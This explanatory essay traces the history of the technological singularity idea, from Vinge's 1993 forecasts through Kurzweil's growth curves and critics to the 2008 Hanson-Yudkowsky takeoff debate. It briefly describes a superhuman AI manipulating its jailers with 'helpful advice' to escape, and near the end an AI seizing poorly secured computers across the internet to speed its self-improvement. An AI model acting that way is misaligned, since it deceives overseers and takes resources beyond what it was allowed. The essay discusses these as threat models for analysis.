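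In 1998 Vinge suggested another way the singularity could fail to happen, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". He imagined that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Each tenfold increase in hardware power would then add the same amount to what software can do. If hardware power grew exponentially, software would improve only at a constant rate, and there would be no runaway. Vinge did not claim this was true, and he admitted he had no measure of software's effectiveness.

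He did propose a test. If programmers went on engineering large systems by deterministic methods, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable methods borrowed from biology, the singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. That was a good guess, since neural networks took over image recognition from about 2012, and today's leading AI systems are networks that engineers train on data instead of writing rule by rule. But the test shows only that software development got past one obstacle, and there may be others.

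#### The case that nobody can prevent it

Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government in the world is "in deadly fear of it". He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or artistic advantage that outlawing it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

This is a good argument against a ban by one country, but a much weaker one against a ban by all countries, which is the case Vinge described. Governments that all expected a machine to destroy them would have little reason to race to build it and a strong reason to watch one another. The ban might still fail because of secrecy or mistrust, but Vinge did not examine how well governments could detect a violation.

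He also doubted that anybody could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being imprisoned by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Each minute for the jailers would last nearly two years for the prisoners, who would have plenty of time to devise "helpful advice" that led to their escape. He thought building rules into the machine would not work either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competitors would prefer the dangerous version.

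The prisoner has only what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a human-level mind running faster. Strong superhumanity would differ in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would reach any human insight. His claims that the future would be incomprehensible depend on strong superhumanity, though most of his arguments for rapid progress require only the weak kind.

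### The dates as they stand in 2026

The paper makes several predictions about timing that people often conflate. In the abstract, Vinge predicted that within thirty years humanity would have the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence. In the main text, he predicted that it would be created within the same thirty years, and added that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Two years later, in the 1995 Wired interview *Singular Visionary*, he allowed fifty years.

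| Vinge's claim | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The technological means will exist within thirty years | March 2023 | Probably right about hardware, unproven otherwise |
| Superhuman intelligence will exist within thirty years | March 2023 | Wrong |
| It would be surprising before 2005 or after 2030 | End of 2030 | Right about 2005, undecided about 2030 |
| It will happen within fifty years, if his ideas are true | 2045 | Undecided |

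Vinge's claim about means is hard to judge. By March 2023 the largest computers exceeded most estimates of the brain's processing power, so he was probably right if he meant hardware. He may instead have meant that engineers would know how to build a superhuman mind, but nobody could have built one on request at that date. If someone builds one in 2029 by enlarging the systems of 2023, they could argue that the means already existed in 2023, but then the claim could be tested only after the fact.

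AI systems now outperform the best people at some kinds of intellectual work, but no publicly known system does so at nearly all of them. Vinge's window is still open, with four years left. If it closes without superhuman intelligence, he would not be strictly refuted, since he said only that he would be surprised and gave no probability. He died in March 2024, a year after the thirty years ended.

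### The critics of 1998

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to have the idea properly examined. Hanson (1998) explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity were usually too wide-ranging to test any one claim, so he chose to concentrate on Vinge's. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge replied, and for two weeks in September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) later reprinted comments by eight of the participants as a book chapter, *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*.

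#### How fast

Hanson's own comment criticised the idea that smarter minds produce even smarter minds ever faster. People who believe this, he wrote, often picture an engineer whose task is to become 1 per cent smarter. If the task stays equally hard, each round takes less time than the last, and the engineer's intelligence reaches infinity on a definite date. But engineers make the easiest improvements first, so the task probably gets harder. If its difficulty rises in proportion to the engineer's intelligence, each round takes the same time and growth is only exponential. If it rises with the square of intelligence, growth is linear.

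He offered some evidence that tasks do get harder. Average scores on intelligence tests had risen greatly during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. For decades, computers had also made chip designers much more capable, yet chips had kept improving at about the same rate. These cases are only suggestive, because human brains were still doing most of the thinking in both.

Max More, a philosopher and a leading Extropian, accepted that human-level AI would come but doubted that a singularity would follow. Human-level minds already exist, and cognitive scientists had not managed to make themselves superintelligent, so he saw no reason to expect a machine of the same ability to do it quickly. Even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford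 similarly argued that adding a simple resistance term to the equations removes any singularity, and that in real life there is always some resistance. Vinge answered that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and would depend little on the people they had left behind.

Vinge mostly repeated his comparison with natural selection to argue that the change would be fast. Hanson took this to mean that faster processors make progress faster, and objected that economic growth had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed. He added that computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on growth.

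The programmer Hal Finney (1998) replied that computers still supplied a tiny share of the world's thinking, and that their effect might show only once they supplied most of it. Hanson answered that even if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its existing rate, the economy might double about every two years. That would have been an astonishing change from the roughly two decades it was then taking, but he was not sure it was fast enough to match what Vinge had described. Max More expected superintelligence to change the world over years or decades, while Vinge had written about "a month or two (or a day or two)".

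A similar argument arose over a scenario by Yudkowsky, in which computers do the research that makes computers faster, much as in Solomonoff's model. Hanson pointed out that the world's population had tripled since 1930 and that the doubling time of computer hardware had not fallen to match. Yudkowsky conceded that the scenario was not plausible as it stood and said he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback.

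Alexander Chislenko, a researcher on the list, questioned forecasters' choice of curve. They had first looked at population, which for a time did follow a hyperbola, then at energy use, and had moved on when each slowed down. They turned next to expansion into space, but moved on to computing before that expansion had time to slow. He suggested that at any moment people pay most attention to whatever is about to peak. Vinge accepted the pattern but thought computing was a special case, because it plausibly leads to superhuman intelligence and energy use does not.

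#### How unpredictable

More commentators objected to the word "unknowable" than to anything else. Bostrom separated three ideas that Vinge had combined: very rapid change, superintelligence and unpredictability. He noted that unpredictability means nobody can have the relevant knowledge, which is a much stronger claim than that nobody has it yet. Anyone who believed the stronger claim would also have no reason to try to steer the singularity towards a good outcome, since no present action would have foreseeable effects.

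In his *Wired* interview, Vinge said that superhuman machines would mean "the end of the human era" and, a moment later, that things would be "completely unknowable" beyond that point. If they were completely unknowable, he could not know that the human era would end, because the machines might leave people in charge. Yudkowsky's 1998 comment had the same problem, since he admitted that he could not model the singularity but was still confident that it would be good.

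Several critics gave examples of what they thought people could predict. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, ordinary economic reasoning should predict some of their behaviour, and Finney thought that Hanson's arguments from selection and evolution might also apply. A mind that wasted its resources would lose ground to one that did not, however clever both were. A forecaster could also start from the values that the builders gave their machine, since it would have the power to make the world fit them. Bostrom acknowledged that this method would fail if a serious mistake gave the machine unintended values.

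Yudkowsky rejected arguments of this sort. He wrote that evolution and game theory would not carry over, because superintelligent design would override what evolution had produced, and he asked whether there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources or more than one agent. The number of agents matters because selection needs a population of competitors that differ from one another. A single dominant mind would have no competitors, so it could behave in ways that would not survive in any competitive economy. Bostrom himself suspected that there might be only one. Economics is therefore quite useful for forecasting a world of many superintelligences but much less useful for a world with one, and in 1998 nobody could say which to expect.

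The physicist Michael Nielsen doubted that superhuman machines would take control. He noted that Richard Feynman, also a physicist, never ran for president, and that humans and bacteria both have good claims to dominate the Earth. Machines, he suggested, might similarly occupy a niche that people do not want. Vinge called this plausible but warned that "second and third rate superhumans" might remain in humanity's part of the world.

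#### Vinge's reply

Vinge said he had never meant that anything becomes infinite, and he agreed with the programmer Peter McCluskey that the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of the word "singularity". He gave up much of his position and kept two claims: that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for "another few years", and that the progress that follows would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances.

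He still felt the strong claim was right, but he had no "killer argument" for it and found a more moderate picture increasingly plausible. In that picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, but a vast unconscious system would supply it with extraordinarily good intuition for making decisions. He also agreed that people should speculate about superhuman minds, and said that if the takeoff were slow, doing so would be "a matter of life and death".

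In a message that Hanson (1998) quoted in *Re*, Yudkowsky said that Vinge's idea was correct but that nobody could debate it without a specific model. Hanson eventually came to much the same view, conceding "O.K. Uncle" on 16 September. He concluded that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge's striking opinions about dates and speed were not part of the concept.

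Hanson was a little harsh, since Vinge did rank the possibilities that week. He put a very fast takeoff through widely distributed computing first and no singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage complex software. That ranking is hard to reconcile with the confident tone of the 1993 paper, and readers who quote the paper rarely mention the ranking.

### Does "we cannot predict" follow from "they are smarter"?

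The example of the chess computer Deep Blue supports a small part of Vinge's claim, namely that people cannot predict a superior mind's exact choices in the areas where it is superior. To conclude that the future is unknowable, Vinge would also need to show that everything important about it depends on those exact choices.

Some things would clearly remain predictable after a singularity. Nielsen pointed out that a superintelligence would still be unable to send signals faster than light, and that mathematicians have proved certain computing problems too hard for any ordinary or quantum computer to solve efficiently. He also noted that predictions are seldom certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody knew for sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but predicting that he would was useful because the odds were far from even.

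Finney used Vinge's own animal comparison to argue that people might make some crude but correct predictions about superhuman minds. Insects do not understand people, but they hardly understand anything, so he thought the fair test was whether their simple model of the world works as well on people as on everything else. It often does. A butterfly flees from large animals, including humans, and fleas and cockroaches do very well around us.

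The example also shows why crude predictions may not be enough. A butterfly may predict people well enough to dodge every child with a net, but it has no defence against insecticide, which may matter more to the survival of its species. Vinge could fairly say that people might likewise be able to predict that a superintelligence will obey physics and gather resources, but be unable to foresee the one action that decides their fate.

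Vinge's comparison of Mark Twain with a goldfish supports his case less well. Twain could have understood the modern world if somebody had explained it to him, but in 1900 he could have predicted the internet hardly better than a goldfish could. The comparison shows a barrier to understanding, but Vinge used "unknowable" for both understanding and prediction. Long-range prediction was already failing before any superhuman mind existed. Superhuman minds might also make the world impossible for people to understand even as they lived in it.

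Hanson doubted even that, arguing that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think in abstractions, while people can. He thought that a mind with general language and reasoning could follow an explanation of almost anything, if slowly and with help. This is plausible for general principles but less convincing for a plan with a billion interacting parts, which a person could follow one step at a time without ever grasping the whole. Hanson replied to this sort of worry that groups already understand things that no member does, but a group of people might still be far too slow.

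### A fixed horizon or a moving one

Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, argued that the singularity is "ALWAYS in the future". As technology improves, people's abilities improve too, and they can see further ahead. To someone from a society with little technology, the internet users of 1998 were already past the horizon, but they did not feel they had crossed anything. Damien Sullivan thought the singularity had arguably happened already. No one person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet companies build them, and a chief executive makes decisions using more processing than any one mind could do.

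Vinge had heard a similar objection long before from a friend in robotics, who told him that the future is intelligible "if you are riding the curve of increasing intelligence", as the friend intended to do. Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman would see a horizon rather than a singularity, but he kept the term "singularity" because he expected the change to be as large as the gap between a chimpanzee and a human, too large for ordinary human flexibility to absorb. He also doubted that the superhuman would still be the same person, just as it would be odd to say that an embryo has learned to understand the world once it has grown into a child.

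Both sides have a point because they are describing different things. The first superhuman mind would arrive on a particular date, the same for everybody, and Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 refers to that arrival. The point at which people could no longer understand events depends on the observer, like the horizon at sea. If some people enhanced their minds in 2030 and others refused, the first group might follow events for decades while the second lost track within months.

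## Kurzweil's curves and the popular press, 1999–2015

Most people who have heard of the singularity know Ray Kurzweil's version of it. Kurzweil was the main developer of the first software that could read print in any ordinary typeface. He said in Edge's interview *The Singularity* that most inventors fail because their timing is wrong, not because they can't get something to work, and that this led him to study technology trends. He proposed a "law of accelerating returns" in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and based his bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) on it.

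Kurzweil (2004) argues in *Kurzweil's Law* that evolution's progress speeds up exponentially because it uses the better methods from each stage to create the next. He treats biology and engineering as one accelerating process, in which evolution created people, people created technology, and people now use technology to create more of it.

### What Kurzweil plotted

His main evidence is a graph of computing power. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted how many calculations per second 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century provided for $1,000, adjusted for inflation. This measure let him compare machines as different as electromechanical calculators and personal computers. The graph covers five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

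Each technology follows an S-curve: it improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off as engineers exhaust its potential. Kurzweil argued that a new technology then takes over, and that the successive S-curves form one continuing exponential. He expected Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, to end by 2019, and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

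Steady exponential growth would make a straight line on his graph, but the data bent upwards. In Scientific American's *merging of mind and machine*, he gave a doubling time of three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by the end of the century. The formula he fitted to the data is

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

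| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2029 | about 10^18 | 10 months |
| 2045 | about 2 × 10^24 | 8 months |
| 2100 | about 2 × 10^58 | 4 months |

The last row is not physically credible. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, even if all of its mass became usable energy. At that limit, the computer that $1,000 buys in 2100 would have to weigh about 40,000 tonnes. Kurzweil's own curve therefore contradicts his claim that computing would not approach such limits this century.

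The curve has done better for nearer dates. In 2025 Nvidia launched a graphics card at about $2,000 (close to $1,000 in 2000 dollars) that performs about 3.4 × 10^15 very simple operations a second. The curve gives 5 × 10^16 for that year, about fifteen times the card's speed. But the curve passed the card's speed in 2021, so the card was less than four years late.

Kurzweil also offered an explanation for the curve. He assumed that a computer's power per dollar, V, is proportional to what people know about building computers, W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, which produces ordinary exponential growth. To get the upward bend, he added total spending on computing, N, which he assumed grows exponentially, and made the growth of W proportional to N × V. These equations lead to a double exponential, although the solution he printed simplifies to growth with t² in the exponent,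 which is not one. The extra acceleration depends on rising spending, and if spending levelled off, growth in the model would return to an ordinary exponential.

Kurzweil also made a broader claim that is harder to check, that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Getting that figure requires counting each whole decade at the rate reached at its end. Smooth doubling gives about 15,000. A more serious problem is that progress has no unit of measurement. Anyone can look up the price of a computer, but there is no agreed way to tell whether the 1990s brought twice as much progress as the 1980s.

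### How he reached 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil predicts that a machine will match human intelligence by 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his repeated claim that by then an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". In *So what is the singularity?*, Kurzweil (2005) gave the date slightly more loosely, as "within a quarter century".

Kurzweil began with hardware. He estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, and that each connection performs 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much computing power around 2023. A tenfold error in the estimate moves the date by only about three years.

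Kurzweil knew that hardware alone would not be enough. He expected the software to come mainly from scanning the brain and copying its methods, with microscopic robots doing the scanning from inside the blood vessels by 2030. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that by 2029 a machine would pass a strict version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a human in conversation.

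The second date, 2045, comes from a calculation in the 2005 book. Kurzweil projected that in the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations a second, roughly the capacity of all human brains together at the 10^16 per brain he was using by then. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on computing, the machines built in a single year would have a billion times that capacity. He considered this profound enough to call it the singularity.

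He could have chosen another threshold. On the 2001 curve, a million instead of a billion would make the date about seven years earlier, and a trillion would make it about seven years later. The estimate also depends on the assumption that a billion times the calculations means roughly a billion times the intelligence.

The sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), kept both dates, the graph of computing per dollar and the idea that people will merge with their machines. Kurzweil has been less consistent about the size of the change. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying that people will multiply their intelligence "a billion fold" by 2045, but in a 2024 Guardian interview he spoke of a millionfold increase, which by his own curve should come several years earlier.

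### A singularity without infinity

Kurzweil's singularity is not a mathematical one. He wrote in 2001 that "the growth rates remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", and that the change would look like a rupture only to people with today's limited minds. *Machines of Loving Grace* explains the name with a function that shoots off towards infinity, but then describes Kurzweil's law as an exponential trend, which stays finite at every date.

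Kurzweil discussed the question with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec in *Singularity Math Trialogue*, which his website published in 2003. Moravec's equations do reach infinity in finite time. In one version, each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power by a fixed factor, so V = e^W, and computers produce new knowledge at a rate equal to their power, so dW/dt = V. Together they give dV/dt = V², the equation of a hyperbola. Kurzweil had come close to this in the 2001 essay, where he admitted that innovations usually multiply a computer's power instead of adding to it, and called his own assumption of simple proportion conservative.

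Kurzweil preferred the equation

dA/dt = kA log A

where A is the growing quantity and k is a constant. Here the percentage growth rate rises with the logarithm of A, much more slowly than A itself. Dividing by A shows that log A grows exponentially, which makes A a double exponential. Suppose that A starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every decade. A is then 100 after ten years, 10,000 after twenty and 100 million after thirty. After a century it has 1,025 digits, but it is still finite. The curve Kurzweil fitted in 2001 obeys this equation exactly, if A is the computing power of $1,000 multiplied by 10^11 and k is 0.0122 a year.

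The three men could not have settled the matter from the data, because the two curves are too similar in their early stages. Which curve is right depends on how much existing knowledge speeds up the search for more.

### S-curves and milestones

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis argued that Kurzweil had mistaken the lower half of an S-curve for an exponential. In the standard S-curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the room for growth has been used. When a tenth has been used, the rate is only a tenth below its starting value, so an observer could easily miss the difference.

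Modis aimed this partly at another of Kurzweil's graphs, which shows milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. It plots the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the milestone happened, both on logarithmic scales, and the points fall roughly on a straight line. Modis had compiled one of the milestone lists himself. He fitted an S-curve to such data and concluded that the pace of change had peaked around the end of the twentieth century and would now fall. He made his case at length in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, a chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues.

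Kurzweil accepted that every single technology follows an S-curve, but he and Modis disagreed about whether the whole series of technologies also levels off. Kurzweil's evidence was that a new technology had taken over from an old one at least four times in the history of computing. Those four cases support his view but do not guarantee that a fifth technology will be ready on time. The transition he predicted has not been smooth. In a comment under a review of Kurzweil's book, John Mashey pointed out that if chip speeds had kept doubling every two years after 2002, they would have reached 90 to 100 gigahertz by 2012. They were still at about 3 gigahertz, and most further gains came from extra processors.

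The choice of milestones is a bigger problem for Kurzweil. People know far more about recent history, so any list they make is likely to include more events from it. If somebody picked one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million, one from 10 million and so on, the gap after each event would be nine tenths of its age, and the graph would show a perfectly straight line whatever had really happened. Kurzweil replied that he had used fifteen lists from different sources and all showed the same acceleration. This rules out one author's eccentric taste as the explanation, but all fifteen authors could have shared a bias.

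### Always near

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, objected that an exponential curve has no special point. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, he argued that the last stretch of an exponential looks nearly vertical on an ordinary graph, wherever the graph stops. If the graph is extended by ten years, the old vertical stretch flattens out and a new one appears at the end. He added that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same graph in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was about to happen.

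Kelly also discussed the graph of milestones, whose line the journalist Kevin Drum had extended by thirty years to the present. The extended line seemed to show the singularity happening immediately. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) called the extension "utterly invalid" because the graph measures time on a logarithmic scale. He said the graph was meant to show only that evolution had accelerated in the past. That is a fair defence, but he had titled the graph "Countdown to Singularity", which suggests a prediction.

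Kurzweil agreed with Kelly that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity is "not a discrete event". But he argued that what matters is the level the curve has reached. When the early internet doubled from 10,000 machines to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. A decade later, growing at the same rate, it doubled from 10 million to 20 million and changed the world.

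Kelly was right about the shape of a plain exponential, and Kurzweil was right that levels can matter. But Kurzweil's answer means that the date must come from a threshold, not from the shape of the curve, and that the choice of threshold must be justified. Neither man mentioned that Kelly's objection does not quite apply to a double exponential. Its doubling time keeps shrinking, so an observer could measure the current doubling time and work out a position on the curve.

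Kelly also doubted that people are clever enough to start the process. He argued that a chimpanzee is much more intelligent than an ant but cannot build a mind better than its own, and that humans might be in the same position. Kurzweil replied that chimpanzees lack the hands to develop technology, while people can already look inside the brain and simulate parts of it. Finally, Kelly argued that nobody notices such a transition from within. He imagined a caveman telling his friends that they had begun to talk, and the friends not believing him.

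### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticised the software part of the forecast in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, researchers must understand the brain in detail, copy one, or create something equivalent from scratch. They considered all three unlikely by 2045 because none of the necessary knowledge is growing exponentially.

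They called the reason the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more", since each closer look reveals more variety among neurons. Under Kurzweil's law, by contrast, each advance makes the next one easier.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book, since the article cited only the 2001 essay. His main argument, which he had already used against Kelly, was that the brain's design must be much simpler than the brain itself, because it has to fit in the human genome, which contains only 30 to 100 million bytes of information after compression. The genome does limit how long the design can be, but a short design can produce something very hard to understand, and much of what an adult brain contains comes from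 experience, not from the genome.

AI Impacts found Allen and Greaves's argument too qualitative to test, because showing that progress is slow does not show that it will miss a particular date. Later events have counted against both sides. In 2006 Kurzweil expected researchers to work out the principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years, and in 2026 they are still far from doing so, so Allen and Greaves were right about neuroscience. But engineers have since built AI systems that hold conversations, write software and prove theorems by training large networks on data, without first understanding the brain or fully understanding the networks. This approach is closest to building AI from scratch, and Allen and Greaves had judged that AI research was unlikely to improve fast.

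### Quiggin on the demand for computing

John Quiggin, an Australian economist, accepted Moore's law but asked how much of the economy it would speed up. In *Singularity draft review*, Quiggin (2005) described the changes Kurzweil promised as almost instantaneous. In the full review, which he reissued in 2012 as *Singularity review repost*, he noted that progress outside computing had become very slow. A haircut took as long as it had a century earlier, and his copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to arrive from America, the same as in his great-grandfather's day.

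His argument depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. If the price halves and people buy three times as much computing, they spend 50 per cent more than before, and elasticity is above 1. If they buy only one and a half times as much, they spend 25 per cent less, and elasticity is below 1.

If the elasticity is below 1, computing becomes almost free, its share of the economy shrinks, and it contributes less and less to growth, however fast chips improve. If it is above 1, computing takes over one industry after another, and each begins to grow at the speed of Moore's law. Quiggin thought this had happened in communications, where he put technical progress at 4 or 5 per cent a year before about 1990 and 70 per cent afterwards. A few years of such growth across the whole economy would make most economic forecasts irrelevant,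 even if it was not quite Kurzweil's singularity. Growth would stay at the usual 3 per cent or so only if the elasticity were very close to 1.

Quiggin guessed in 2005 that the figure was slightly above 1. When he reposted the review, a commenter, JW Mason, replied that official statistics almost force it towards 1, because they count a faster computer sold at the same price as a larger quantity of computing. Mason cited figures showing that the American stock of computers rose 133 per cent in adjusted quantity from 2001 to 2011, but only 3 per cent in dollars. He took this as proof that there would be no singularity.

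Quiggin (2026) republished the review on 19 October 2026 in *The Singularity has been postponed*, adding the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The argument about elasticity gives no dates, so it does not support that figure. A second reissue in November, *The singularity and the knife-edge*, is more careful. It says that superintelligent agents, if they became a reality, would let AI take over the economy. Otherwise, AI might transform coding and mathematics but leave many other fields much as they were, and investors in data centres would lose most of their money. Quiggin found the second outcome slightly more plausible but added that "no one can tell for sure". He is right to be cautious, because elasticity can change. Demand for computing in 2011 reflected what computers could do then, and a machine that can do a lawyer's work has many more possible buyers than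 a faster spreadsheet.

The question also matters for Kurzweil's model, because his double exponential requires spending on computing to keep growing exponentially. If the price elasticity of demand were below 1, falling prices would reduce that spending.

### How the story reached the public

The term "technological singularity" made Kurzweil famous, but *The Age of Spiritual Machines* mentions it in only one footnote, according to *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The book's best-known reader was Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who published the cover story *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired in the spring of 2000.

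Joy told readers he might be helping to build "the technology that may replace our species". He expected machines powerful enough for this by about 2030, and he worried at least as much about genetic engineering and tiny self-copying robots, which a small group might release. His fear did not depend on a sudden leap in intelligence. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work. Kurzweil opposed giving it up, but he defended Joy's forecast when a Nobel laureate said self-copying machines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil answered that, because progress was accelerating, a hundred years of progress at the current rate would take only twenty-five years.

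In June 2008 IEEE's magazine Spectrum, which goes to several hundred thousand engineers, published a special report on the singularity with a range of opinions. In it, the science journalist John Horgan wrote that singularity enthusiasts expected people to become "immortal software-based humans", by 2030 in Vinge's version, though neuroscientists still had no idea how a brain produces a conscious mind. The same year, Horgan debated Kurzweil before hundreds of supporters at a conference in San Jose. Horgan (2025) recalls in *The Singularity Cult* that he responded to Kurzweil's slides of rising curves by pointing to cancer and schizophrenia, against which medicine had made little progress.

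Time put the subject on its cover in February 2011, with the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". A footnote on the cover made this conditional on believing that humans and machines will become one. In the article, Lev Grossman called the singularity a serious hypothesis about the future of life on Earth and also reported objections to it. But the headline took Kurzweil's date, a point on a smooth curve, and made it the year of a single event affecting everyone. Kurzweil had calculated 2045 as the year when annual computer production would reach a certain capacity, and he expected medicine to extend lives gradually, beginning well before then.

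Films showed the change happening even faster. In *Terminator 2* (1991), engineers switch on a military computer that learns "at a geometric rate", meaning exponentially, and it becomes self-aware 25 days later. In *Transcendence* (2014), the hero tells an audience that a thinking machine would soon exceed the combined intelligence of everyone who ever lived, and that some scientists call this the singularity. After his colleagues upload his mind, he builds machines within a few years that can heal sick people and also control them. In *Her* (2013), talking operating systems outgrow their owners within months and then all leave together, without harming anyone.

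Tim Urban's *The AI Revolution* (2015) brought the idea to a very large audience online. Urban called AI "by far THE most important topic for our future". He began with Kurzweil's accelerating progress, then moved on to Good's intelligence explosion. In one of his scenarios, a machine takes decades to reach the understanding of a four-year-old child. Within an hour it has solved the deepest problem in physics, and ninety minutes later it is 170,000 times as intelligent as a human. Kurzweil predicted a gap of sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity. His graphs show no such jump, though a reader who came to Urban's scenario through them could easily think they supported it.

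### The comparison with religion

Since at least the 1990s, critics had compared the singularity to the Rapture, the moment when some Christians expect God to lift believers into heaven. The novelist Ken MacLeod made a joke of the comparison in *The Cassini Division* (1998), and "the rapture of the nerds" became a standard insult. Kelly wrote in his essay that in both stories a single event is due soon, and those who live to see it escape death and receive repaired bodies and great wisdom.

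Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the comparison more carefully in *Apocalyptic AI*, a 2008 article that he expanded into a book two years later. He found in Moravec's and Kurzweil's popular books the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which the writer feels out of place in the present world, expects a new one to replace it, and hopes to enter it in a purified body. In the modern version, people would upload their minds into machines, and evolution, rather than God, would bring the new world about. Geraci wanted to explain why the story appeals to people and how it wins prestige and money for research, more than he wanted to refute it.

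Nils Gilman's *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (2026) applies the comparison to people who fear AI as well as to those who welcome it. It draws on the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who thought modern mass movements try to bring the Last Judgement into ordinary history. Kelly told Gilman it seemed "kind of silly" to think that AI must either make people immortal or kill them all.

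In the 2005 book, Kurzweil replied that he had come to his views by studying technology, not by looking for a substitute for religion. A forecast's likeness to religion has no bearing on whether it is true. Stories of a great flood are religious too, but a geologist who predicts that a dam will burst may still be right. The comparison can at most give a reason to suspect wishful thinking. There is some reason to suspect it in Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, and takes many pills in the hope of living for ever. His wishes could have influenced his choice of threshold, but they cannot have influenced the price of computers, which anyone can check without knowing what he hopes for.

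## Fast or gradual takeoff: the debate from 2008

While the press was making Kurzweil's dates famous, some of the people who took the singularity most seriously were dropping the word. In June 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a blog post, "Optimization and the Singularity". His institute reprinted it in 2013 as "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", having by then changed its own name from the Singularity Institute to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky (2013) explained in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that people now often used "Singularity" for any general speed-up of technology or the economy, which is a different claim from Good's.

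Researchers argued about how long the takeoff would last and whether one project would get far ahead of all the others. The second question depends partly on the first. Suppose the second-best AI project is six months behind the leader. If takeoff lasts a week, the leader has a superintelligence months before its rival's takeoff begins. If takeoff lasts three years, the rival's takeoff begins when the leader is only a sixth of the way through, and the rival has time to copy, buy or steal much of what the leader has learned.

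### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden, local jump

In November and December 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, the economist who had organised the 1998 discussion of Vinge, argued on their shared blog about whether takeoff would be fast or gradual. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their slang for an AI that improves itself very quickly.

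Yudkowsky began by distinguishing a process that makes improvements from the things it improves. Evolution produced better and better animals, but the animals hardly ever improved evolution itself (sexual reproduction is one of the few exceptions). Scientists have kept improving science with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. Progress has sped up anyway, because each discovery makes others possible. A machine that could redesign its own mind would add a second feedback loop, because its discoveries would also make it better at discovering things. He therefore expected growth faster than exponential.

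On this account, an AI below some threshold can make little progress in improving itself, just as a chimpanzee could not redesign its own brain. Above the threshold, each improvement leads to more. Yudkowsky expected the fastest improvement to come when an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers.

More hardware could push a system over the threshold. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to finish its current list of improvements to itself. It then takes over poorly secured computers across the internet, or rents a great many. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times faster, the changes would take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement would also run on the larger machine.

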